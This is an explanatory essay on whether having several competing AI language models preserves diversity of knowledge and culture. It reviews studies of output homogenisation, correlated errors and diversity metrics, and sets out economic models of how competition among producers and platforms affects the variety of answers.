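# When does having several AI models preserve diversity of knowledge and culture?

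## What would it mean for several AI models to preserve diversity?

Language models are computer programs that write text in response to requests. People use them to look up facts, draft letters, revise for exams and ask for advice, mostly through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. Because so many people draw on a handful of sources, researchers have begun to ask whether knowledge and culture will become more uniform, which they call homogenisation.

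A common answer is that competition will preserve many viewpoints, because several companies build models with different slants and people can choose among them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call the political version of this idea "neutrality through diversity". They argue that no single system can be neutral, but that a variety of biased systems lets users compare answers or pick the system that suits them, much as readers do with newspapers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use techniques for steering models, treats the plurality of models as a value in itself and urges governments and researchers to embrace competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a World Economic Forum audience that three or four assistants from a couple of companies would be too few for cultural diversity or democracy, and that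 open-source models would supply the rest.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers can match each other in overall performance and still keep distinct strengths. Rivals may also benefit from being different. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if every other employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, a firm can gain by looking for good candidates the algorithm misses.

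The argument starts from the number of models, but we can't tell from that number how the models differ or who uses them. Ten models might all give the same answer, or they might give different answers while nearly everyone uses one of them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that AI agents which look independent may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Many current models also contain components that engineers call "experts", but developers train these components together towards one objective, and *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that they therefore share the same blind spots. Fisher and colleagues themselves think that most current models lean liberal and that competition has not yet produced the diverse ecosystem they describe.

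### Within a model, across models, among people

Diversity can exist within one model's answers, across models, or among the people who use them. It can increase in one of these while decreasing in another.

Suppose three models are asked for a good novel about war. One always recommends *War and Peace*, another *Catch-22*, and the third *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Each model is as narrow as it could be, yet together they offer three books. If the developers broaden their models so that each recommends the three books equally often, every model becomes more diverse, but the models no longer differ from one another, and a reader learns nothing by trying another one. If the models instead stay as they were and every reader uses the first, everyone is recommended *War and Peace*, however different the other two models are.

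Experiments on writing show a similar split between the individual and the group. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike, with similarity scores rising by 10.7% when writers had access to one idea and by 8.9% when they had access to five. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that this happened because all the plot ideas came from the same prompt. They had one language model write ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, habits of thought and literary tastes, and had another produce 30 plots as each persona. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from the same persona scored 87.4 on average and plots from different personas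 82.9, compared with 91.0 for 30 plots from the original prompt. The stories people then wrote from the persona plots were, as a group, about as varied as stories written without AI. So fairly narrow sources can still lead to varied writing across a group, provided that they are narrow in different ways. However, all ten personas ran on one model, so the experiment supports using varied sources but doesn't test whether varied developers would help.

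Diversity also depends on how people use a model. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes several experiments in which AI help improved each person's work but made the collection more uniform. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, reports an extreme case from a toy-design task, in which only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas people had on their own. But in experiments on inventing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (2026) found that the metaphors became less varied when the AI supplied the ideas and stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and the AI polished the wording. Comparing models with one another could not have predicted that difference.

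### The space of valid answers

People want to preserve epistemic diversity, which is the range of distinct claims, explanations and methods of inquiry that a population has available or in use. So far "diversity" has meant little more than variety, which a model could produce just by making up a different wrong answer every time.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, make this measurable for a single question. They define a system's coverage as the portion of the set *A* of all valid answers that appears in the set *A′* of answers the system gives. Coverage is narrow when the overlap falls below a threshold that depends on the size of the set and on what the user needs. Errors and rewordings don't add to coverage. When there are too many valid answers to list, as with poems or proofs, one sorts them into kinds and counts the kinds.

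Narrowness is harmless when *A* has one member. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight types on this basis in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. A mathematics problem has one right result but may have several methods of reaching it, so only the methods should vary. A riddle or a request for advice has no single right answer, so repetition is a loss. Questions about history fall in between, since credible sources can support different perspectives, but a model pushed to differ for the sake of variety may misrepresent events. Kirsten and colleagues add that a standard answer often serves one person well. It becomes a concern when the user wants to learn or compare, or when millions of people receive it.

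Researchers asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession and to prove a mathematical statement. Together, the models wrote about between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia lists, depending on the profession. When asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept giving Euclid's classical proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

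The percentages need care because Wikipedia's lists are incomplete and biased, and because a hundred short texts about one physicist each will always score low against a list of several hundred. The repetition is better evidence. In ten attempts at the same prompt, models produced on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Every model produced more when asked outright for alternatives, so some of the knowledge that seems to be missing is knowledge the model doesn't offer by default. Different models also leaned towards different names, so using several widened the range, but the combined range was still a small part of the names available.

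This account fits knowledge better than culture. Cultural diversity is the range of languages, values, styles and practices in a population, and no reference list can be used to settle which values are valid. Kirsten and colleagues rely on an outside standard for validity and accept that for moral questions it may depend on social norms, so whoever writes the list decides much of the result. They also distinguish epistemic diversity from the representation of groups. A model that always named the same scientist from each continent would represent every continent but cover almost none of the field.

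### Two ways to count

Suppose we have grouped the answers and know how common each one is. A plain count misleads, because it gives a rare answer the same weight as a dominant one. Ecologists met this problem with species and use the Hill–Shannon number, which converts a set of unequal shares into the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse:

D = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

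Here pᵢ is the share of answer *i*, and H is the entropy of the shares, which measures how uncertain the next answer drawn is. Four answers with 25% each give H = ln 4, so D = 4. If one answer has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the large share contributes 0.14 to H and each small one 0.15, for a total of about 0.59. D is then exp(0.59), or about 1.8, which means the four answers are only as diverse as about 1.8 equally common ones.

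*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) applies the formula to models instead of answers. Its experiments weight all models equally, so D equals the number of models. In real use, the natural weights are each model's share of traffic, and four quite different models with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent give a D of 1.8.

Wan and Kalman, following the policy scholar Andy Stirling, separate diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly they occur) and disparity (how different they are from each other). The Hill–Shannon number measures variety and balance but not disparity, so four near-copies with equal shares still score 4. The score therefore depends on deciding beforehand what counts as a different kind. Jain and colleagues found that AI judges given a definition suited to the task came closer to human opinion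 about what counts as different than general measures of vocabulary or meaning did.

When people consult several models to check a fact, what matters is whether the models make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics deals with this. If *n* sources are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent sources would:

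effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of sources is *n* when they are independent (ρ = 0) and 1 when they are copies (ρ = 1). For ten models with ρ = 0.6, it is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models with the same ρ hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 1.7.

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67, on measures that discount extreme cases, among 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine larger models from seven developers judge whether one sentence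 follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Even these figures may make the models look better than they are, because an average can hide the questions that all of them get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, compared predicted and actual failures on a set of hard exam questions. From the average correlation, a standard statistical model predicted that every model in the pool would be wrong on 0.5% of questions, but the actual figure was 3%. The paper describes this simple estimate of the gap as overstated, and it rests on few questions, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

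The effective number of independent sources also has limits. Models that guessed at random would score very well on it, because their errors would be uncorrelated. For tasks with no wrong answers, such as writing a poem or choosing a present, the measure can't be used, and one has to go back to counting kinds of answer.

### How developers make a model

The way developers make models helps explain why different models might share answers or errors. Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and picks up broad knowledge. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward the outputs that people or automated checks prefer, and penalise others. The preference score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually value. Finally, developers connect the model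 to other software, such as web search or a database. The system can then retrieve documents for the model to draw on, so its answers can include facts that were not in its training text. Training text, search results and user feedback are evidence channels, routes by which information about the world or about people reaches a model.

Rival developers could do all of this differently, or much of it alike. How much a second or a tenth model adds probably depends on how much they differ, and on whether users notice the differences and can act on them. Fisher and colleagues' version of the argument already works only if people can choose or combine systems and know how those systems are biased. Four hypotheses make such requirements explicit. Any of them may be false or unnecessary, and all four together may not be enough to preserve diversity.

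1. Several models preserve more diversity when people can, in practice, leave one AI system for another or use several at once.
2. They preserve more when developers optimise them for different proxies, so that a answer which scores badly with one developer may score well with another.
3. They preserve more when no single party controls what passes through the evidence channels that all or most models use.
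4. They preserve more when the beliefs, values, languages and practices of small groups stay visible in the data that developers and auditors collect.

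## Do the leading models give different answers?

To measure how alike AI models are, researchers have given many of them the same requests and compared the answers. Models from different companies often produce the same idea when asked for something creative, but they mention rather different facts when asked about a topic. On multiple-choice exams, they pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about what these results mean, because people's answers to the same question also tend to be similar, and few of the studies measured how similar.

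### The same metaphors and slogans

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for slogans, stories or ideas. They had 25 models answer 100 of these requests, 50 times each, to measure separately how much each model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are.

They compared the 125,000 texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual similarity score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a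 collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct style, they would all have come from one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. So the models are partly distinguishable, but we don't know how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 writers who really were different had written them.

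*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity in models' answers back to before post-training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) examines how much 105 models conform in the answers they choose.

### What counts as similar

Whether 0.8 is a high score depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between random answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is too low. Any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar compared with, for example, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

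They proposed a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They sorted answers from Jiang and colleagues' data by idea, once with a clustering program and once with a language model that read the texts. Pairs of answers with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from sharing a topic, a length and a chatty tone.

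Some of the similarity remains, however. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. Because the 61% compares each model only with itself, the gap is better evidence of repetition within models than of similarity between them.

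The dispute is clearest in the models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers on a two-dimensional chart, they saw a large group around rivers and a smaller one around weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers form one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

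This corrects the description, but it hardly helps the case for diversity. Someone who asked a second model for a metaphor about time would usually get the river again, and this finding doesn't depend on embeddings. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

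Because models produce some rare ideas, they can also give other answers if users ask for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, the most common idea fell to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the labelling model could not classify about 40% of the answers, up from 20%. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance.

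### Are people more varied?

We can't tell whether models make culture more uniform without knowing how varied people's answers are on the same task. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and most people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would presumably say "bee". A model that keeps giving the common answer might vary less than people do, or it might accurately reflect how they answer. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set from paid online participants, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

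*Large Language Models Are Homogeneously Creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared models with people on standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a shoe or naming words that are as unrelated as possible. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study and two similar ones as finding that models' individual answers score about as well as people's or better, but that their answers as a group are much less varied. In one of the studies, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists of unrelated words.

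These comparisons are the best evidence that models give a narrower range of answers than people do. But they come from short tests with standard instructions, so they don't measure the gap for the letters, slogans and explanations that people actually request. The tests also compare many people, who each answer as themselves, with models that all receive the same instructions. Real users word their requests in different ways and add their own details, which should make the answers they receive more varied.

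### Two trends in opposite directions

Patel and colleagues, a group at Duke University that includes Wenger, asked whether models are becoming more alike. They used two sets of prompts. The first asked for unusual uses of ten everyday objects, and the second was Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. They gave each prompt once to each of 69 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and got usable answers from 68 models on the first set and 67 on the second. They then sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different providers' models.

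For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the 100 everyday requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models didn't drive the result, the calculation was repeated 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group, and the trend was downward every time.

The fall is about a fifth for unusual uses but only about 4% for everyday requests, which are closer to what people ask for. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so models whose lists had become more alike in format or length could seem to be converging on ideas. They call their analysis preliminary and leave checks on length and structure to future work.

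Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging trend in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They wanted to measure facts instead of general resemblance, and they point out that embeddings are poor at this. The embedding model that Patel and colleagues used gives a similarity of 0.94 to a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and a sentence denying it.

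Wright and colleagues instead tested 27 models from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT models. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, most of them people and events from 12 countries. Another language model split the answers into about 70 million individual claims, and a program grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. They then calculated the Hill–Shannon number, here the effective number of different claims, for each model and topic.

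Between 2023 and 2025, this number rose in three of the four families and stayed roughly flat in Qwen, though it fell for the largest Llama models. Models also scored higher when they could draw on retrieved web pages, and smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. But no model matched the first 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, about 16% below the 3,110 for the web pages. (The paper gives the gap as 18.6%, which is roughly how far the web pages are above GPT-5.) Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because their sample of web pages captured less of the available variety than their sample of model answers did.

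They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia to see whose knowledge the models gave. For five of eight countries, the claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one, and the local-language one was not a significantly better match for any country. So a model can produce more and more claims about Ethiopia or Brazil while drawing mostly on what people have written in English. They did not check whether the claims were true, so an invented fact raises a model's score as much as a real one.

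The two trends are compatible. Patel and colleagues measured the distance between companies' models, while Wright and colleagues measured the range within each model. Each model can become more varied while the differences between models disappear, as with the three models that recommended war novels. Something like this might be happening, but these two studies can't show it, because one used creative tasks and the other factual ones, and they tested different models with different measures.

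Wright and colleagues compared the model families with each other at a single point in time, using the most diverse model from each. The mixes of claims differed a lot, which suggests that asking several models would turn up more information. The web pages differed from all the models more than the models differed from each other. I expect some of the difference between models comes from the method, because it counts partly overlapping claims as separate, and even two batches of answers from one model would contain different rare claims.

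### Shared mistakes

Exams with known answers can show whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That is much more often than chance. Models picking among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

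But wrong options aren't equally tempting, and questions aren't equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the verdict depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they should both be right or both be wrong this often:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

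If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.64 + 0.04). Now suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model has an independent 60% chance on each of the hard ones. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but they agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, which makes 76%. The extra eight points look like evidence of a shared flaw, but they arise only because some questions are harder than others.

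To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed a formula that psychologists use to analyse human test results:

probability of a correct response = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model *j*, dᵢ reflects how easy or hard item *i* is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as its own item, so the formula can also account for especially tempting wrong options. Then they measured how much agreement the formula did not explain.

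They applied this to two collections of exam results. One covered 72 models, including prominent commercial ones, and the other covered 451 models, mostly open-weight ones that anyone can download and run. In both, the leftover agreement was much smaller than under simpler baselines, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The formula learns which questions are hard from the models' answers, so if all the models share a weakness, it will treat the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity showed up only when other companies' models were added for comparison. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the results for the 72 models can't settle the matter.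 They do find some monoculture among the 451 models, because those models fell into two groups that matched who built them more closely than which subjects they were good at.

The choice of baseline matters most for explaining why models agree. A user who checks an answer with a second model is misled when both give the same wrong answer, whether the cause is a tempting wrong option or a flaw in the training data. Raw agreement on errors therefore still helps in judging how useful a second opinion is, even if it is weak evidence of whether developers have made their models too alike.

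Gorecki and Hardt (2025) studied 50 models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found neither a pure monoculture nor pure multiplicity. They use "multiplicity" for models that perform about equally well but disagree about individual cases. Their finding fits the exam results, where models share many errors but are far from identical.

### Similar wording, different approaches

People may still produce different work even when models give similar answers. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to build the best predictive model. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, covering the years before and after AI coding assistants became common.

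His opening example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that others can reproduce a result involving chance. Programmers generally think the choice doesn't matter, but many use 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Around the time ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, almost 92% did.

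Burtch then compared whole programs, using both the literal text of the code and embeddings designed to capture what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the text became more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar the programs' approaches were. The convergence was strongest in routine matters, such as variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data, and he found none in the choice of machine-learning algorithms. He attributes this to people telling the assistant which method they want and letting it fill in the rest.

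The evidence for this contrast is mixed. Measured by the average distance between programs, the approaches might have converged as fast as the text, because the range of plausible trends in approach includes the decline he found in the text. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions the programs in a contest span, shows a clearer difference, since it fell for the text but not for the approach. But contests in which more programs had AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, with an effect about half as large as for the text. Unlike someone writing a routine email, Kaggle competitors also have a reason to try something different, because they are rewarded for beating their rivals.

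Still, the distinction applies to the other studies too. Embedding similarity scores can rise because models share a tone, a format or an idea, and only some of these would reduce epistemic diversity. Shared wording may matter for cultural diversity even when the ideas differ, since people want to preserve styles too.

### What a second model adds

How much someone gains from asking another model depends on the task. If they want a metaphor or a slogan, a second model will often give the same main idea, and they may do as well by asking the first model for a different one. If they want an overview of a historical event, another model will probably mention different facts, although a web search is likely to add more. If two models give the same answer to a difficult exam question, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

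The evidence that models concentrate on a few ideas is fairly strong, because researchers find this both when they label the ideas and when they compare embeddings. The evidence that models are steadily converging is weaker, since it comes mainly from one preliminary study that found only a small change on everyday requests. It is also unclear how much narrower models' range of ideas is than people's outside standard creativity tests. So far, models from different developers differ in some of the facts they mention and some of the mistakes they make, but much less in the first idea they offer.

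## Does competition push models apart or together?

If most models offer the same slogan or metaphor, someone who offers a different one could stand out. This is a common economic reason for expecting markets to protect diversity, and Raghavan (2024) models it mathematically in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. In his model, people such as writers, artists and marketers use AI to produce things for an audience. When two of them produce the same thing, they share the attention or money it brings in, so each has a reason to produce something different.

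### When it pays to differ

Suppose two producers can each give a popular answer worth 1 or a rarer answer worth 0.6. If both give the popular one, they split its value and get 0.5 each. Either could get 0.6 by switching, so one of them does, and the audience gets both answers. If the rarer answer is worth only 0.4, neither producer gains by switching, so both stay with the popular answer, even though the audience would have gained from the rarer one.

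More competition can change this. Three producers who all give the popular answer get 0.33 each, so one of them would gain by switching to a rarer answer worth 0.4. If *n* producers all give the popular answer, each gets 1/*n*, and one of them gains by switching to a rarer answer worth *v* only if *v* is greater than 1/*n*. For an answer worth 0.01, that takes more than 100 producers.

The example assumes that the producers can tell which of them should switch. Raghavan mostly studies producers who can't, because they all use the same AI tool in the same way. Each decides how often to give each answer, and chance decides which one comes out. If a rival gives the popular answer with probability *p*, the popular answer brings in 1 − *p*/2 on average, and the rarer one, worth 0.6, brings in 0.6(1 + *p*)/2. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.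 Here, that means the two amounts must be equal:

1 − p/2 = 0.6(1 + p)/2, so p = 0.875

Each producer gives the popular answer 87.5% of the time, so the two give the same answer about 78% of the time. The audience would get the most value if each gave the popular answer only 62.5% of the time. If the rarer answer is worth 0.4, both producers always give the popular one, although the audience would be best served if each gave it 71% of the time.

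Raghavan proves that this pattern holds for any number of producers and answers. In his model, a producer who gives an answer worth *d* receives

payoff = d / C^γ

where *C* is the number of producers who give that answer and γ is how heavily the market penalises duplication. If γ is 0, duplication costs nothing. If γ is 1, the producers split the value equally, and if γ is extremely large, only unique answers earn anything. Adding producers or raising γ makes the equilibrium more diverse, or at least no less so. But it is never more diverse than would be best for society, because someone who moves to a popular answer ignores what the others lose. The damage has a limit, since the equilibrium always provides at least half of the greatest possible total value.

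The model also assumes that users can make a tool's answers more or less varied but can't change their order, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. Suppose a tool ranks a good answer first, a wrong one second and another good one third. A user who wants the third answer more often has to accept the wrong one at least as often as the third. Giving different answers therefore means making more errors, and how many more depends on how good the answers further down the list are. This is why the tool that is best for a user without rivals can lose most of the market when users have many rivals. A tool that ranked every answer by its true value could keep the whole market, but its users would still vary their answers. So in this model, competition protects the variety of what people produce, which doesn't always require a variety of tools.

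### The Scattergories experiment

Raghavan tested his predictions on Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player asked for a fish beginning with S might avoid "salmon" and try "snapper". He simulated games with six small open-weight models on 25 letter-category pairs. A seventh model judged whether the answers were valid. The main analysis changed the scoring so that players with the same answer split the point, because under the original rule the theory predicts no gap between the equilibrium and the social optimum.

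In the simplest version, all players used the same model and chose only its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Consistent with the theory, the equilibrium temperature rose as Raghavan added players but stayed at or below the level best for the group.

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of players. With a single player, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better, because much of Llama 3.1's extra variety at high temperatures was wrong answers. When players could choose between these two models, a lone player preferred Llama 3.1, but most players in larger games chose Phi-3.5. In every pairing of the six models, both kept some users once there were enough players. Raghavan similarly found that when four image generators competed to match app icons, the generator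 that was best on average did not take the whole market.

He also checked whether rewording a request could replace switching models. He gave each model 11 prompts, some of which asked for creative answers nobody else would think of. Changing the wording affected the order of the answers much less than changing the model did, and when a program grouped the results by similarity, the groups matched the six models exactly. This supports using several models, at least when they are as different as these six.

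The experiment shows that a market could reward a model for its range even if the model scores worse on an ordinary benchmark. But Raghavan calculated what well-informed players would do in a game designed to penalize duplication, and did not observe a real market. The models were also much smaller than the ones most people use.

### Platforms that choose for their users

Many people don't choose a model themselves. Canva, a design service, runs image models such as Stable Diffusion inside its own product, so its users get whichever models Canva picks. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study this kind of market in *Market Games for Generative Models*. Developers offer a pool of models, each platform picks one, and each group of users goes to the platform whose model suits it best, splitting evenly between platforms that tie. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by how well its model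 serves them.

Suppose two platforms compete for users, half of them programmers and half novelists. Using Wei and colleagues' numbers, a coding model scores 0.90 with programmers and 0.35 with novelists, while an all-rounder scores 0.85 and 0.80. If both platforms run the all-rounder, each gets half its average score, or about 0.41. If one switches to the coding model, it takes all the programmers and gets 0.45. The other keeps the novelists and gets 0.40, more than the 0.31 it would get by copying its rival. The platforms stay different even though the coding model is much worse on average.

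Wei and colleagues split the payoff into two parts:

payoff = (T + δ) / N

Here *N* is the number of platforms and *T* is the model's average score across all users. δ adds a bonus for the groups the platform wins and subtracts the model's score with the groups it loses. For the coding model, *T* is 0.625 and δ is 0.275, so with two platforms the result is (0.625 + 0.275) / 2 = 0.45. The platforms can settle on any combination of models, whether the same or different, if no single platform could raise its *T* + δ by switching.

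This restates what an equilibrium is, but it shows why average quality doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose the weaker model instead scores 0.60 and 0.65, and the stronger one 0.70 and 0.95. The gap between their averages is still 0.20, but both platforms choose the stronger model because the weaker one isn't best for anyone. In other cases there is no stable outcome, and the platforms keep switching models in a cycle.

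### How new models and platforms can do harm

Now suppose a developer releases a model that scores 0.91 with programmers and 0.77 with novelists. Both platforms adopt it and get 0.42 each. If one of them went back to the all-rounder, it would win all the novelists but get only 0.40. The score for programmers rises from 0.90 to 0.91, but the score for novelists falls from 0.80 to 0.77. A model that suits novelists better is still available, but neither platform gains by offering it.

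Wei and colleagues describe this as a loss for minorities, although the two groups in their example are the same size. The reasoning is even stronger for a small group, because a platform that wins that group gets fewer users. They also give a formula for how large a majority has to be before a uniform market is stable, but it fails in their first example, where it implies that both platforms would stay with the all-rounder even though one would gain by dropping it.

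They argue that adding platforms can also lower welfare, meaning the average quality users get from the best platform for them. Their example doesn't show this, because they assign some welfare figures to the wrong combinations of models. With the scores they print, a third platform raises welfare from about 0.200 to 0.210.

A simpler case, in which 70% of users are programmers and 30% are novelists, does show a loss. An all-rounder scores 0.80 with both groups, while a coding model scores 0.81 with programmers but only 0.10 with novelists. A platform with no rivals runs the all-rounder, so welfare is 0.80. When a second platform enters, it can take all the programmers with the coding model and get 0.567. The original platform would then get 0.24 from the novelists, but it can get 0.299 by copying the newcomer. Both platforms end up with the coding model, and welfare falls to 0.597. With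 three platforms, each would get only 0.199 if all ran the coding model, so one returns to the all-rounder to serve the novelists, and welfare rises to 0.807.

The loss depends on every programmer switching models for a difference of 0.01. If the programmers split evenly between the all-rounder and the coding model, neither platform would gain by leaving the all-rounder. The example shows that going from one platform to two can hurt a minority, but it doesn't show that this is common.

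Wei and colleagues also prove a condition under which entry does no harm. If a new platform enters a market in equilibrium and picks the model that is best for it, and no existing platform then wants to change its model, neither welfare nor the number of different models in use can fall. This is because every model that users had before is still available. In the example, the third platform's arrival meets the condition, but the second's doesn't, because it leads the original platform to abandon the all-rounder.

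In the paper's simulations with image models and six groups of users, adding platforms generally improved welfare. But when three platforms chose among five models under six different mixes of users, all three picked the same model in three of the mixes. One of the paper's diversity measures would not detect this because, like the Hill–Shannon number, it ignores how different the models are. The simulations used variants of a small image generator and invented preferences, so they don't show how often real platforms converge.

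### Do models respond to a reward for differing?

Both theories assume that someone works out what is rewarded and acts on it. As people hand decisions to AI systems, the models may have to do this themselves. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can. It gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were offered a reward for matching another participant's answer, and the rest were offered one for giving a different answer. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward.

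The table shows how often two answers to the same question agreed.

| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, but they still gave the same answer more often than people did. Two different models reduced their agreement by roughly three-quarters, about the same proportion as people. They ended up more alike than people mainly because they had started out more alike. Copies of the same model diverged less, which is a point in favour of having several models.

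Individual models varied widely around these averages. Agreement between copies of Google's Gemma 3 was 92% without a reward for differing and 93% with one, while agreement between copies of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 65% to 11%. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and such models were generally better at diverging. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

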